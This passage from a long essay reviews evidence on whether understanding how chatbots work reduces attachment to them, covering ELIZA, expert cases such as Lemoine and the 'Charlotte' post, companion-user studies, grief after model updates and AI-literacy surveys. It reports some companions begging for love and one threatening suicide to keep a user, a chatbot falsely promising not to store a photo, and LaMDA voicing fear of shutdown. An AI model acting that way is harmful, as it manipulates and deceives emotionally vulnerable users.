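Other rules make the copying harder to notice. The program uses each pattern's reassembly rules in turn, so that it does not repeat itself. In the script printed with Weizenbaum's paper, a user who made the same accusation again would next see "REALLY, I HATE YOU", which Weizenbaum presumably meant as a question. Some keywords also take priority over others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I", so the program asks who in particular the user is thinking of.

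When a sentence contains no keyword, the program prints something like "PLEASE GO ON" or returns to an earlier remark. Near the start of Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman says that her boyfriend made her come here. At the end she types only "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. A reader could easily take this for a therapist's insight, but the program had stored the earlier sentence because it contained the word "my", and the script supplied the rest of the question.

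A patient reader can learn how ELIZA works in an afternoon and then work out its replies by hand, which nobody can do for a language model. So if explaining how a chatbot works can ever reduce attachment to it, it should do so for ELIZA.

Weizenbaum had a professional interest in the illusions computers can create. Shrager argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) that he wanted a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret a machine in conversation, and never set out to build a chatbot. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) similarly describe ELIZA as a sophisticated platform that popular accounts have reduced to a pattern-matching therapist. Weizenbaum's first paper, "How to make a computer appear intelligent" (1962), described a simple strategy for a board game that nevertheless produced "a wonderful illusion of spontaneity". He had therefore been studying illusions for years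 when he told his stories about ELIZA's users, and he was looking for good examples.

### What Weizenbaum claimed in 1966 and in 1976

Weizenbaum's 1966 paper on ELIZA opens with the maxim that to explain is to explain away. He wrote that once someone explains a program's workings plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away". In his account, the observer then thinks "I could have written that" and sees the program as a curiosity instead of as intelligent. Weizenbaum said he wanted his paper to change readers' view of ELIZA in this way.

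This is close to the common assumption, but it is only about how intelligent the program seems. Weizenbaum did not say that the observer would stop enjoying its company.

Later in the same paper he sounded less confident. He wrote that users supply much of the sense in the conversation by crediting their partner with knowledge and insight. Some of his subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. These subjects lacked identity knowledge, so they are not evidence against his claim about explanation. He also saw a danger in relying on computers, because people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output and would have to judge how far to believe it.

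Weizenbaum sounded much more alarmed in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In the main passage, which Berry and Ciston (2024) reproduce, he says he was startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR. He gives the example of his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and "therefore surely knew it to be merely a computer program", but who asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. He concluded that even a short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

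The paper and the book could both be right. An explanation might persuade a user that ELIZA is a curio without making her any less keen to talk to it.

Weizenbaum had also told the story before, and drawn a milder lesson from it. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) offers the secretary's request as proof that the program maintains an illusion of understanding. He then complains that it does so by hiding its misunderstandings, and says nothing about emotional involvement. By 1976 he had spent years arguing with psychiatrists who wanted to use programs like ELIZA for treatment. In a recording included in an episode on ELIZA by the radio programme and podcast 99% Invisible, he says the real break came over the claim that ELIZA had therapeutic value. That dispute gave him a reason to stress how strongly people had reacted, though it does not show that he exaggerated.

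### What the secretary anecdote establishes

Weizenbaum is our only source for the incident, and his accounts differ. In 1967 he wrote that the secretary asked for permission to try the program. In the recording he says he called her into his office, sat her down at the keyboard and looked over her shoulder to check that everything was working. The first account suggests that she was curious about ELIZA, or even drawn to it, whereas in the second she was doing what her employer asked while he read what she typed.

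Berry and Ciston considered whether Weizenbaum's secretary existed. They noted that he liked to trick people and then reveal the trick, and wondered whether he had combined several users into one or repeated an MIT joke. In August 2024 they added that they were now highly confident they knew her name and were still debating how to acknowledge her. She was therefore probably real, but no account by her has been found.

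Later writers have often confused her with the woman in the sample conversation. That conversation is poor evidence of anyone's feelings, since Weizenbaum seems to have edited it. The woman hopes to get along with her father in a version from March 1965, but with her mother in the published versions. Retellings can turn this edited text into a scene. For example, Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* describes a woman typing these lines at a terminal in 1966, just after Weizenbaum has introduced her to the program.

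In both written versions, the secretary knew that ELIZA was a program, and there is little reason to doubt it. She had also watched Weizenbaum program, but that teaches an onlooker very little about how ELIZA's decomposition rules worked. Weizenbaum's 1966 claim was about people who had heard a plain explanation, and he never said that he gave her one, so her behaviour does not test that claim.

The secretary's request for privacy suggests that she was ready to disclose something to a program, which is behaviour, the third of the four outcomes, but it does not show that she was attached to the program. DOCTOR asked users about their troubles, and Weizenbaum instructed new users to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist. A secretary in the 1960s who had begun to type something personal, or something that only looked personal, had good reason to want her boss out of the room, just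 as people prefer to write their diaries alone. Weizenbaum does not say that she came back the next day or missed ELIZA when she could not use it.

Weizenbaum's second piece of evidence has the same weakness. When he proposed to record and examine people's conversations with ELIZA, users accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. He took this as a sign that they were talking to the computer as if it were a person. But they were objecting to Weizenbaum reading their conversations, and they might have objected just as strongly if he had asked to read their notebooks.

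In the 1976 passage, Weizenbaum also wrote that many programmers have strong emotional ties to their computers, often formed after only a short time. This remark bears more directly on expertise, because programmers know how computers work. But it was a general impression and he named no cases, and a programmer's tie to a computer may be more like a driver's love of an old car than a user's bond with a companion chatbot.

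### Experts who trusted, courted or warmed to a machine

Experts can disagree about what a program can offer. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, who fell out with Weizenbaum, later wrote PARRY, a well-known chatbot that imitated a person with paranoid schizophrenia. Years afterwards he told an interviewer that if a patient reported feeling depressed, he would sympathize, "and so will the machine". He understood how such programs worked and still proposed to treat patients with them. He trusted them in a way related to reliance, but there is no sign that he felt close to a chatbot himself.

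Robert Epstein, an American psychologist, formed a bond with a chatbot even though he had directed the first Loebner Prize competition in 1991, in which judges tried to tell chatbots from people by typing to them. In 2007 he admitted in *Scientific American Mind* that he had spent months exchanging affectionate e-mails with Ivana, a program he had met through an online dating service and believed was a Russian woman. Ivana's letters never quite answered his, and when he eventually sent a line of random characters, he received another long letter about her mother.

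Few people knew more than Epstein about how chatbots fool people, but he did not know that he was writing to one. Once he thought to use his knowledge of chatbots, he knew what test to try, and the result ended the romance. His case supports labelling bots on dating sites, but it cannot show how understanding the mechanism affects someone who already knows that their partner is a machine.

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and clinical psychologist at MIT, responded socially to a robot even though she knew what it was. In *Life on the Screen* (1995), she describes visiting Cog, a humanoid robot torso that Rodney Brooks and his colleagues were building, also at MIT. Cog's head turned to follow her when she came in, and she was embarrassed to find that this pleased her. She then competed with another visitor for its attention. She remained sceptical about the project, but she wrote that she had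 behaved "as though in the presence of another being".

Turkle was not an engineer, so she had only a general knowledge of how Cog worked. But she knew exceptionally well how machines influence people, having studied people's responses to computers for well over a decade. When she met Cog, she felt a moment of pleasure and behaved in some ways she had not intended. She did not come to believe that Cog had a mind, and she did not report missing it afterwards. Alief fits her account best among the theories of why a response may outlast a belief. Cog also had eyes and followed movement, cues that a text chatbot lacks, so her visit is weaker evidence about ChatGPT than about robots.

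### Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, began testing the company's language model LaMDA for biased and hateful output in 2021. In June 2022 he told the *Washington Post* that he believed LaMDA was sentient, and he published edited conversations in which its replies described a fear of being switched off. Google said the evidence did not support his claim, put him on leave and dismissed him the following month.

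Lemoine had identity knowledge. He told the newspaper that if he had not known LaMDA was a computer program, he would have thought it was a seven- or eight-year-old who happened to know physics. He also knew far more about such systems than most people do, although he was testing LaMDA and had not built it. He said he had reached his view as a priest and then tried to support it with experiments. He did not claim that his technical knowledge had led him to it.

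Blake Lemoine, often cited as an expert who became attached, mainly formed a belief about LaMDA's mind. He also showed some signs of affection. Before he lost access to his work account, he wrote to about 200 colleagues that LaMDA was "a sweet kid" and asked them to take good care of it. Someone who sincerely believed a program could suffer might write this out of duty, without depending on the program for comfort. The AI Attachment Scale would count such concern as normative regard.

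Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president who led AI research at Google, wrote in *The Economist* that same month that he had felt the ground shift under his feet when talking with such models, and that he increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent. Yet he was one of the two executives who examined Lemoine's claims and dismissed them. AI researchers in general are similarly divided about machine minds.

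### The engineer who fell for Charlotte

A case from January 2023 comes closest to contradicting the common assumption. An engineer who had worked on AI for some years published a post titled "How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI" on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The post made an impression on people in the field. The Cognitive Revolution's *Mind Hacked by AI* is a podcast reading of it, and the host says he has thought about the post often since it appeared.

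The engineer had looked down on chatbots. Out of curiosity he used Character.AI, a service for conversations with invented characters, to create "Charlotte", whom he described in one line as an artificial general intelligence designed to be the ultimate girlfriend. He expected cute, flat talk about romance. Charlotte's replies were good enough to sustain conversations about determinism, personal identity and other subjects he usually discussed with only a few friends online. Within days he was in love. He missed her when he closed the window, and he noticed how easy it was to reopen, since she would never scold him or lose interest.

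He knew throughout that Charlotte was an AI, and he used his knowledge of how language models work all the time. If he disliked a reply, he had the software generate others and continued from the best one. He could therefore see that each reply was one sample among many, which was strong evidence that nobody with settled opinions was writing them. He reconciled this with his feelings by reasoning that he too would have said something different if somebody had sneezed at the wrong moment, so it was normal for Charlotte to vary. He had drawn a conclusion about people from a fact about language models, much as Capraro expects in cases of LLMorphism, and the conclusion made Charlotte seem more human to him.

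A reader with hundreds of hours of experience with language models replied that exploring alternative continuations had the opposite effect on them. If the conversation had not established whether a character was a man or a woman, or had been lying, the answer could differ between continuations. A real person's past is fixed, and for this reader the discovery shattered the impression of a human being. The engineer answered that he could still love someone who was confused about their past.

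The reader who had lost the illusion still reported intense emotions towards such characters, and said they had often felt more understood by them than by almost any human. If this is accurate, the knowledge changed what the reader believed the characters were, but much of the feeling remained.

The engineer's account also gives some support to the theories of make-believe and desire. Critics told him that he had steered the conversation around Charlotte's mistakes, as people do on a date. Someone else objected that he already knew she was an AI and was willingly deceiving himself for the sake of the experience. He replied that this was exactly what he had struggled to put into words.

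It is still a single pseudonymous post, and it covers only days of use. He was also deeply worried about advanced AI and wanted to warn others, which gave him a motive to dramatize the story. On the other hand, the story embarrassed him in front of the readers whose respect he probably valued most. His analysis of why he kept coming back shows good influence knowledge, but he wrote it afterwards, so we cannot tell whether he had that knowledge when it could have helped him.

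### Staff of AI companies

Lilian Weng, who led work on safety systems at OpenAI, undoubtedly understood how language models work. In September 2023 she wrote on X that she had just had an emotional, personal conversation about stress with ChatGPT's voice mode, and that she "felt heard & warm". She had never tried therapy but thought that this was probably it. OpenAI had announced the voice feature that same week, so her post was also good publicity. Taken at face value, the post shows that a chatbot can comfort someone who knows precisely how it works. However, she described only one conversation and did not mention a lasting bond.

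In August 2025, *Wired* reported that more than 200 people had attended a funeral in San Francisco for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic had retired in July. The funeral was also a party, with mannequins representing the models and a mock ritual to resurrect Claude 3 Sonnet, so some guests may have been grieving and others may have come for the joke. Because so many people in San Francisco work on AI, some of the guests must have understood language models well, but we can't tell from the attendance figure whether those guests were grieving.

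AI lab staff have reasons not to describe such feelings in public. An engineer who admitted to loving a chatbot might lose her colleagues' confidence, especially if her job was to judge whether the chatbot was safe. The few public accounts may therefore be a small fraction of the cases, though they could also be nearly all of them.

### What a list of cases can show

One exception is enough to refute the strong version of the common assumption, that technical understanding always prevents attachment. Most of the famous cases do not qualify. The secretary probably didn't know how ELIZA worked, and Epstein didn't know he was talking to a program. Turkle and Weng described passing feelings, and Lemoine mainly held a belief that LaMDA was sentient. The engineer who fell for Charlotte does qualify, if he described himself truthfully. His account alone is weak evidence, but the strong version was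 never very plausible, since hardly any kind of knowledge protects everyone who has it. Some doctors smoke, for example, despite knowing the risks.

Most people who hold the assumption would accept a weaker version, that understanding makes attachment less likely. A list of cases, however long, cannot test this because it leaves out the experts who did not become attached. Suppose we knew of 50 attached experts, and that 2% of all other chatbot users were attached. These numbers, like those in the table, are invented.

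| Experts who use chatbots | Attached experts | Share attached | Compared with 2% of other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% | Two and a half times as high |
| 2,500 | 50 | 2% | The same |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | A quarter as high |

The same 50 stories, equally striking, could appear whether experts are unusually vulnerable to attachment or unusually safe from it.

In practice we don't know the 50 either. Some people are too embarrassed to disclose their attachment. On the other hand, a journalist has more reason to write about an AI engineer who loves a chatbot than about an accountant who does, so experts may be overrepresented in the published cases.

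Even an accurate count would leave two difficulties. The first is that people who work on chatbots probably spend more time with them. Suppose that experts spend four times as many hours in conversation as other users, and that the risk of attachment rises in proportion to the hours. In the middle row of the table, where both groups have a rate of 2%, experts would then have a quarter of other users' risk per hour. Their knowledge could be protecting them well even though the rates are equal.

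The other difficulty is that people choose to become experts. Someone who has loved talking machines since childhood is more likely to study them, and perhaps also more likely to become attached to one. If so, experts could have a high rate of attachment even if their knowledge reduced it. The field could also attract people who care little for conversation, which would bias the rate downward. To separate the effect of knowledge from that of personality, researchers would have to teach some people how a chatbot works and compare them with similar people they had not taught.

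## Interviews and forum studies of users who know it is a program

The engineer who fell for Charlotte is a single case, but researchers have collected many more accounts by interviewing people with AI companions and reading their online posts. These accounts describe how people can know that a companion is a program and still be attached to it, and what happens to that attachment when a fault or an update makes the program obvious.

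### What attached users say they know

Ma, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 adults who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, a paper presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI. They recruited participants on Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and spoke to each for 40 to 90 minutes in English or Chinese. Only one participant had set out to date an AI. One woman had asked ChatGPT for workout advice before the conversation drifted to her unhappy marriage, and a former federal employee had wanted help with a legal case. They knew from the first message that the chatbot was a program, before they had any feelings about it.

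The participants disagreed about what sort of thing they were talking to. A truck driver who moderates a forum for people with AI partners said that it sends believers in AI sentience elsewhere with their "delusional nonsense". Yet he spent Valentine's Day under the stars with Sunny, his AI girlfriend, after connecting a telescope to his phone so that she could see the view. His human girlfriend was jealous and asked him to stop buying Sunny gifts and taking her on dates. The woman who had wanted workout advice ordered wedding rings that her AI partner picked. She cried with guilt after posting their intimate conversations without asking his permission.

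One woman thought her chatbot partner had wishes and a right to privacy, while a truck driver apparently believed nothing similar about his chatbot, Sunny. Both had formed a bond. A lesson that persuaded her of his view would have changed her beliefs about her partner's mind, but his example suggests that she could have stayed attached.

*Beyond Human Bonds* (Nikolajczyk, Maier, Prawitz and Dogruel, 2026) reports in-depth interviews with 12 users of the chatbot Replika, who described meaningful bonds with a supportive companion that did not judge them. Users often took comfort from Replika without expecting a mutual exchange, so these bonds did not depend on believing that it cared about them.

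Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, found the same attitude on a larger scale. They sorted 5,370 posts and their comments from 11 Reddit forums into themes. The forums ranged from r/Replika to ones on mental health and religion. Users treated the exchanges as emotionally important while saying they knew these were artificial. One user was attached to a character they knew was fictional, and dreaded losing one of their few reliable places to vent.

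Another had cried to an AI character while depressed and felt comforted, until the chatbot switched to standard crisis messages, which felt impersonal and made things worse. This user had known all along that the listener was not real. The comfort ended when the chatbot's manner changed, and the user had learned nothing new about it. (Huang and colleagues paraphrased posts to protect the people who wrote them, so the exact wording cannot show how firmly anyone held a belief.)

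These users mostly report identity knowledge, such as "I know it's just code," which a person can say without knowing anything about tokens. The clearest testimony about mechanism knowledge comes from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a subreddit for people with AI partners that had more than 27,000 members when it was studied. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analyzed its 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025, using software to group them by theme and a language model to classify them. One member regularly questioned a companion called Wren about his code and what drove his answers. The member wrote that hearing about the logic and probability was what made them fall for him: "Only made my feelings stronger, weirdly."

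People commonly expect the opposite. But the member learned the mechanics from Wren, and a language model's account of its own workings may be wrong, because the model generates it the same way as any other text. A partner who answers awkward questions also seems honest, and that may have attracted the member more than the mathematics did.

The classification suggests that few members believed their companions were people. Some 42% of posts showed fairly strong anthropomorphism with what the researchers call suspension of disbelief, 7.5% showed conscious role-play, and only 1.3% treated the companion as fully human. This is roughly what the make-believe account would predict, but the figures are uncertain because a second language model given the same task agreed only moderately with the first. The subreddit also bans discussion of AI sentience, so members who believe in it cannot argue for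 it there.

### Reasons to prefer a machine

Some users like AI companions partly because nobody is there. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) draws on interviews with 16 young adults who had dated AI companions, most of whom also shared diary entries. One woman said that talking to hers let her socialize for the day without having to feel that she had "bothered anybody". A man had confided in his human girlfriend, who told a friend, and soon his whole circle knew. He felt safer with an AI company, to which he was "only one person living in the countryside of Brazil".

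A member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI with borderline personality disorder said that her brain searches every conversation with people for a hidden insult. She said this stops when she talks to her AI companion, Solin, which leaves her more energy for her human friends.

These comforts depend on knowing that the companion is a program. If the first woman came to believe that hers had feelings, she would have to worry about boring it. A lesson on how language models work would confirm that nobody is there to bother, which might make her more comfortable with the companion.

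For *She's Like a Person but Better*, Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 people and drew on 30 interviews with heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika. They found that human-like qualities attracted users of both. Many users seem to want human warmth without the difficulties of dealing with a human.

However, this sense of safety rests partly on mistaken beliefs. Ma and colleagues interviewed a woman who wanted to send her AI partner a photo of herself but worried about privacy. The chatbot told her it would not store the photo, so she sent it. But a chatbot has no authority to promise what a company will do with its users' data. She later found a hard-to-find setting that controlled whether the company could train on her conversations, and felt that she had been deceived all along. If she had known beforehand where her messages went, she might have kept the photo to herself and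 felt just as close to the chatbot.

Some products also take away the advantage of having a partner with no needs. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), a companion paper to *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, describes AI companions that claimed to need the user's care and begged for love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. Remembering that a program produced the threat should help a user at such a moment, but knowing that companies profit when users stay would help more.

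### Blaming the company

Many users know that companies shape their companions, and resent it. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied what people write when an update, a shutdown or their own decision disrupts the relationship. They gathered 307,717 posts from five subreddits and used a language model to pick out 86,551 that seemed relevant. They then analysed about 800, stopping when further batches showed no new patterns. Users commonly distinguished the companion from the platform that ran it. One wrote of watching the company "tear my companion apart piece by piece".

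Some users saw their companion as separate even from the language model, and complained that the ordinary chatbot kept interrupting their partner. When Replika stopped allowing erotic roleplay in 2023, its users received scripted refusals. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, a researcher named Rocha says many users believed a filter had replaced what their Replika wanted to say with these refusals.

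The users were right that the refusals were scripted and that a companion has separate parts, some of which only the company can change. But they were wrong to suppose that the companion still had its own wishes, unchanged, behind the script. They worked their fairly accurate understanding of the software into a love story in which the company keeps the lovers apart.

A user who distrusts the company may still lack influence knowledge. If she thinks the company only interferes with her companion, she may not notice that it also uses the companion to influence her. For example, she could be furious about a filter and still take the companion's appeal to guilt as a sign of love.

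Poonsiriwong and colleagues found only a small minority of users who treated their companion and the model as the same thing. One had what they called an AI family in OpenAI's GPT-4o and had finally understood that each numbered version "is literally a different neural network". This user reasoned that the family might keep its memories after a move to GPT-5, but its members would not be the same beings. Users who thought this way tended to accept the change instead of trying to undo it. Knowing more about how the models work may therefore have changed how they behaved after a loss, although this user still wrote of a family.

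### Technical skill in the service of the bond

Attached users often work hard to learn the technology. About 37% of the posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI mention ChatGPT or OpenAI, and fewer than 2% mention Replika, so many members have to build a companion out of a general assistant. Experienced members write tutorials for newcomers. In one, a member recommends asking the companion to describe its own style in detail, saving this "voice DNA", and pasting it into ChatGPT's custom instructions whenever the personality drifts.

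Another member planned a document that listed a companion's mood, health, sleep, hunger and recent reading. At the start of a chat, the companion would generate a random number for each, and the results would determine her manner that day. The user expected to enjoy these changes, which in a person would be signs of an inner life, despite having written the procedure that produced them.

Users can have this kind of skill without knowing much about how the model works. One popular piece of advice is to tell the companion whenever its tone is wrong: "Do it enough, and it learns." The advice can work, but the explanation is wrong. Chatting does not usually retrain the model, and the corrections work only because they stay in its input.

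Nine of the 17 people in the study by Ma and colleagues had made their own partners by designing a persona or training an AI on data they chose. One participant ran her partner on her own equipment for privacy. Another moved his partner to a new platform but left everything in place on the old one, because "that body is still part of her". Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe users who transferred a companion's "essence" with exported chats, prompts and summaries. One user reported that he or she had partly "reincarnated" a companion on Google's Gemini.

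Much of the conversation in these forums is about such upkeep. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) had three language models code 5,504 posts from eight companion communities. Of the 2,500 posts about the user's own chatbot, 39% were mainly about the relationship, 21% about continuity (memory, personality changes, moving to another service) and 18% about technical matters. *Technically Love* (2026) examined more than 3,300 posts by people who said they had an AI romance. According to Fabes, only 6% of these had explicitly positive intimate content, and most were about technical problems, moderation or unwanted chatbot behaviour.

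People post when something breaks, so these shares exaggerate how much of a relationship is spent on maintenance. Still, they show that many attached users regularly run into version numbers, filters and lost memories. If reminders that the companion is a program were enough to end a bond, few of these relationships would last, but 30% of the posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI described more than six months of use.

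Many users probably develop the skill after becoming attached, since hardly anyone would write a style guide for a chatbot they did not care about. A survey could therefore find that attached users know more about AI than others do, even if teaching people about AI made them no more likely to become attached.

### Grief after updates

An update can make it obvious that a companion is a company's product. De Freitas and his colleagues used two updates as natural experiments (Boles, *Chatbot attachment issues*, *Harvard Gazette*, September 2026). The first was Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in February 2023, and the second was OpenAI's August 2025 release of GPT-5, which many users found colder than GPT-4o. The researchers classified 54,861 posts from the Replika and ChatGPT subreddits, covering the 30 days before and after each update.

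| | Negative posts before | Negative posts after |
|---|---|---|
| **Replika, February 2023** | 13% | 38% |
| **ChatGPT, August 2025** | 20% | 33% |

Posts expressing sadness and anger over a loss rose along with negative posts in general, and users wrote that the chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The rise in negative posts alone would not demonstrate grief, because customers also complain when a firm takes away a feature they paid for. Of the posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These figures are based on the words users wrote, not on diagnoses. De Freitas himself expects Reddit users to react more strongly than the average person.

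OpenAI had announced its update in advance, whereas Replika's was sudden. The warning may have softened the reaction, but the difference could equally be due to Replika being the more intimate product. The warning did not prevent distress. The Decoder reports that Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest against the change and found that users mourned the model as they would a dead friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option, then set its final shutdown for 13 February 2026. Some users mourned it again, although they had known for months that the company could withdraw it, as four people with AI companions told Semafor for *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*.

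Individual posts show people grieving for companions they knew were programs. A married man had role-played as a prince protected by a female knight, and uninstalled the app because he thought about that world constantly. He wrote, "I know she was just lines of code," but said that the emotions had been real and that he felt broken. Another user kept loading old conversations into the chatbot to revive a companion, and called this an addiction, despite knowing that she was not real and would soon glitch and "die again".

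Disavowal explains that second case better than the "computers as social actors" theory, which attributes social responses to a lack of attention. This user was thinking about the machine's nature while trying to bring the companion back.

There is some evidence on the other side. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who called the chatbot "she" or "he", referred to it by a personal name and used words like "soulmate" tended to express intense grief. Those who treated it as a tool mostly complained about poor service. If thinking of the chatbot as a tool causes the milder reaction, teaching people to think that way could spare them some pain. But the researchers judged both how users saw the chatbot and how they reacted from the same posts, and heartbroken people may be more inclined to write "she".

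Telling people the truth after they have become attached may also hurt them. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, describing a loss, posted GPT-5's statement that it was not the same being as the old companion and would not pretend to be. The statement was a fair description of a new model, but the post gives some support to the argument that reminders may distress users.

### Bonds that faded when the machinery showed

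Some bonds weaken when users notice how a companion works. Of the 16 young adults studied in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, 13 had experienced conflicts with their companions and seven had broken up with them, though five later went back.

One woman hardly spoke to her companion for a time because she kept wondering whether he liked her or was only programmed to seem so. She doubted him again with each new version, unsure whether he was still himself or a different model with his memories. Another woman could talk about a film with her companion, but realized that the companion was searching the web for things to say: "She wasn't seeing it." The woman first changed the relationship from a romance to a friendship and later ended it.

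These two women are the best evidence in this group of studies for the common assumption that understanding the program reduces attachment to it. Each noticed something true about how it works and then pulled away. One had wanted to be liked and the other had wanted someone to share experiences with, so both attachments depended on beliefs that the facts could undermine.

Memory failures are harder to interpret. One man stopped telling his companion about arguments with his mother because the companion's "context keeps breaking" and he would have had to explain everything again. He might have tired of a forgetful human friend for the same reason. The companion had become worse at what he used it for, which is different from discovering that it was a machine. Dogruel and her colleagues found that Replika users noticed memory problems but that the problems did not hinder the relationship much,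 perhaps because the failures were milder or the users had expected less.

Boredom can also weaken attachment. After long use, one member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI still loved his companion but could predict its replies, and its sweet words had begun to sound hollow. Another member, who had felt ashamed from the start, found that "everything felt cheap" when a glitch in the text reminded them that the feelings were not real. Neither mentions a lesson or explanation about how the program works.

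Other participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* became less attached to their chatbots and left because their own lives had changed, without learning anything new about the chatbots. One no longer needed his companion once his exams were over, and another deleted the app about two months after a breakup, when she was seeing more of her friends.

### Who is missing from these studies

Ma and colleagues accepted only people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Pataranutaporn and colleagues could collect only the top-ranked posts from a forum where favourable accounts are welcome. Like the list of attached experts, both samples omit anyone whose knowledge kept them from becoming attached, but they leave little doubt that people can have that knowledge and still be attached.

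None of the studies tested users on how language models work. They rely on what users said about their own knowledge, and users have reasons to say that they know. A participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* said that people would call him crazy if he told them about his companion, and someone who expects ridicule would naturally begin with "I know it's not real." Some who write this may feel less certain at other times. Search methods can add to the problem. Fabes used "I know not real but" as one of 21 search terms, which would bring in extra posts by people who say this.

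## Surveys of AI literacy, attachment and trust

Unlike the interviews, surveys can include people who never became attached. Researchers can ask chatbot users how close they feel to the chatbot and how much they know about AI, then check whether the answers are correlated. They usually call this knowledge "AI literacy" and measure it in several ways, and the choice of measure can reverse the result.

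### Tests, self-ratings and job titles

Some researchers test people's knowledge of AI. For *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) drafted 47 questions and kept 25 after feedback from data scientists, programmers and ChatGPT. The questions cover where companies use AI, how it works, good practice and regulation. For a shorter test, they had Claude and ChatGPT write questions on 17 published "competencies" and chose one question for each. Only some of the questions test mechanism knowledge. The results were similar when Tully and colleagues analysed the technical questions separately, but people who did well on one part of the test usually did well on the others, so this analysis does not cleanly separate mechanism knowledge from other knowledge of AI.

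Other researchers ask people to rate themselves, often on a 12-item scale. Respondents say how far they agree that, for example, they can use AI skilfully in their daily work or pick the best AI product for a task. *Beyond Overlap* quotes another item, "I am always alert to the abuse of AI technology." This is closer to influence knowledge, but a person could agree with it without being able to name an abuse. None of these statements is about how a model produces text. Someone who spends every evening with a companion app could honestly agree with the first two, so a self-rating partly measures experience and confidence, and confident people may overrate themselves.

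A few studies measure expertise by occupation instead, comparing AI researchers with the public. Publishing at a leading AI conference is better evidence of expertise than any short quiz. But AI researchers differ from other people in education, income and interest in the subject, and many do not work on language models.

### Who wants to use AI

Across seven studies, Tully and colleagues mostly found that people who knew less about AI wanted to use it more. When they polled four groups, between 64% and 74% of each predicted the opposite. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would target AI products at more knowledgeable customers.

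The researchers first compared 27 countries. They measured literacy with an index of AI "talent" from the news company Tortoise Media, which combines AI job titles, programming activity and coursework. They measured receptivity, or readiness to use AI, with a 2021 Ipsos poll that asked people, for example, whether AI products made their lives easier. Agreement was about six percentage points lower in a country with twice the talent score. Adjusting for the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, reduced the difference by about two-fifths. A comparison of countries also cannot show which individuals are keen on AI, because a country's engineers could love it while everyone else there distrusts it.

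The other six studies tested individuals. The last column of the table gives the change in receptivity that went with one more correct answer.

| Participants | Questions in test | Measure of receptivity | Change per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | 25 | Willingness to use AI for writing assignments (1–5) | −0.05 |
| 401 online workers | 17 | Use of AI over the past six months (1–5) | −0.09 |
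| 1,006 people, representative of the US | 25 | Preference for AI over a human for 5 tasks (1–7) | −0.10 |
| 1,000 online participants | 17 | Favourable views of AI products (1–7) | −0.04 |
| 1,099 online workers | 25 | Preference for AI over a human for 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 |
| 1,006 members of a consumer panel | 17 | The same preference, for 10 tasks that seem to need human qualities | −0.12 |
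| | | The same preference, for 10 tasks that do not | +0.08 |

Among the undergraduates, those who answered ten more questions correctly were on average half a point less willing to use AI, on a scale from not using it at all to handing in its text unchanged. About 42% of the undergraduates failed an attention check, but the result was still significant without them. The study of past use is more persuasive, because frequent users scored lower even though using AI should teach people something about it. The difference remained after Tully and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge, enthusiasm for technology, desire for autonomy and gender.

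The researchers' explanation is that people who know little about AI find it magical. Low scorers were more likely to agree that AI seemed like wizardry, and that its workings would look like a magic show if they could see them. In the study that measured awe, low scorers reported more of it, but they also rated AI as less capable than high scorers did and were more afraid of its effects on humanity, so their interest in AI did not come from a belief that it was better or safer.

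Tully and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the difference in receptivity this sense of magic explained. In the representative US sample, they estimated that it explained between 0.01 and 0.03 of the total difference of 0.10, or at most about a third. In the study that added awe, the total difference was smaller, and the estimated combined effect of magic and awe was large enough to account for most or all of it.

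The consumer panel provides the best support for the explanation. Tully and colleagues asked half of the panel about tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, and the other half about similar tasks that do not, such as checking a news outlet's sources. High scorers were less keen than low scorers on AI editorials but keener on AI fact-checking. If people who understand AI disliked it in general, they would have been less keen on both.

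These results fit Weizenbaum's 1966 claim that a program's magic crumbles once someone explains it. But they are correlations, since Tully and colleagues did not teach participants about AI. The researchers say that people's AI literacy is difficult to change much in a short time.

Receptivity to AI also differs from attachment to it. A student could let AI write a poem about falling in love in Venice without feeling anything for the AI. One of the 26 tasks was recommending a romantic partner, which is very different from having AI as a partner. No participant reported whether a chatbot comforted them or whether they would miss it.

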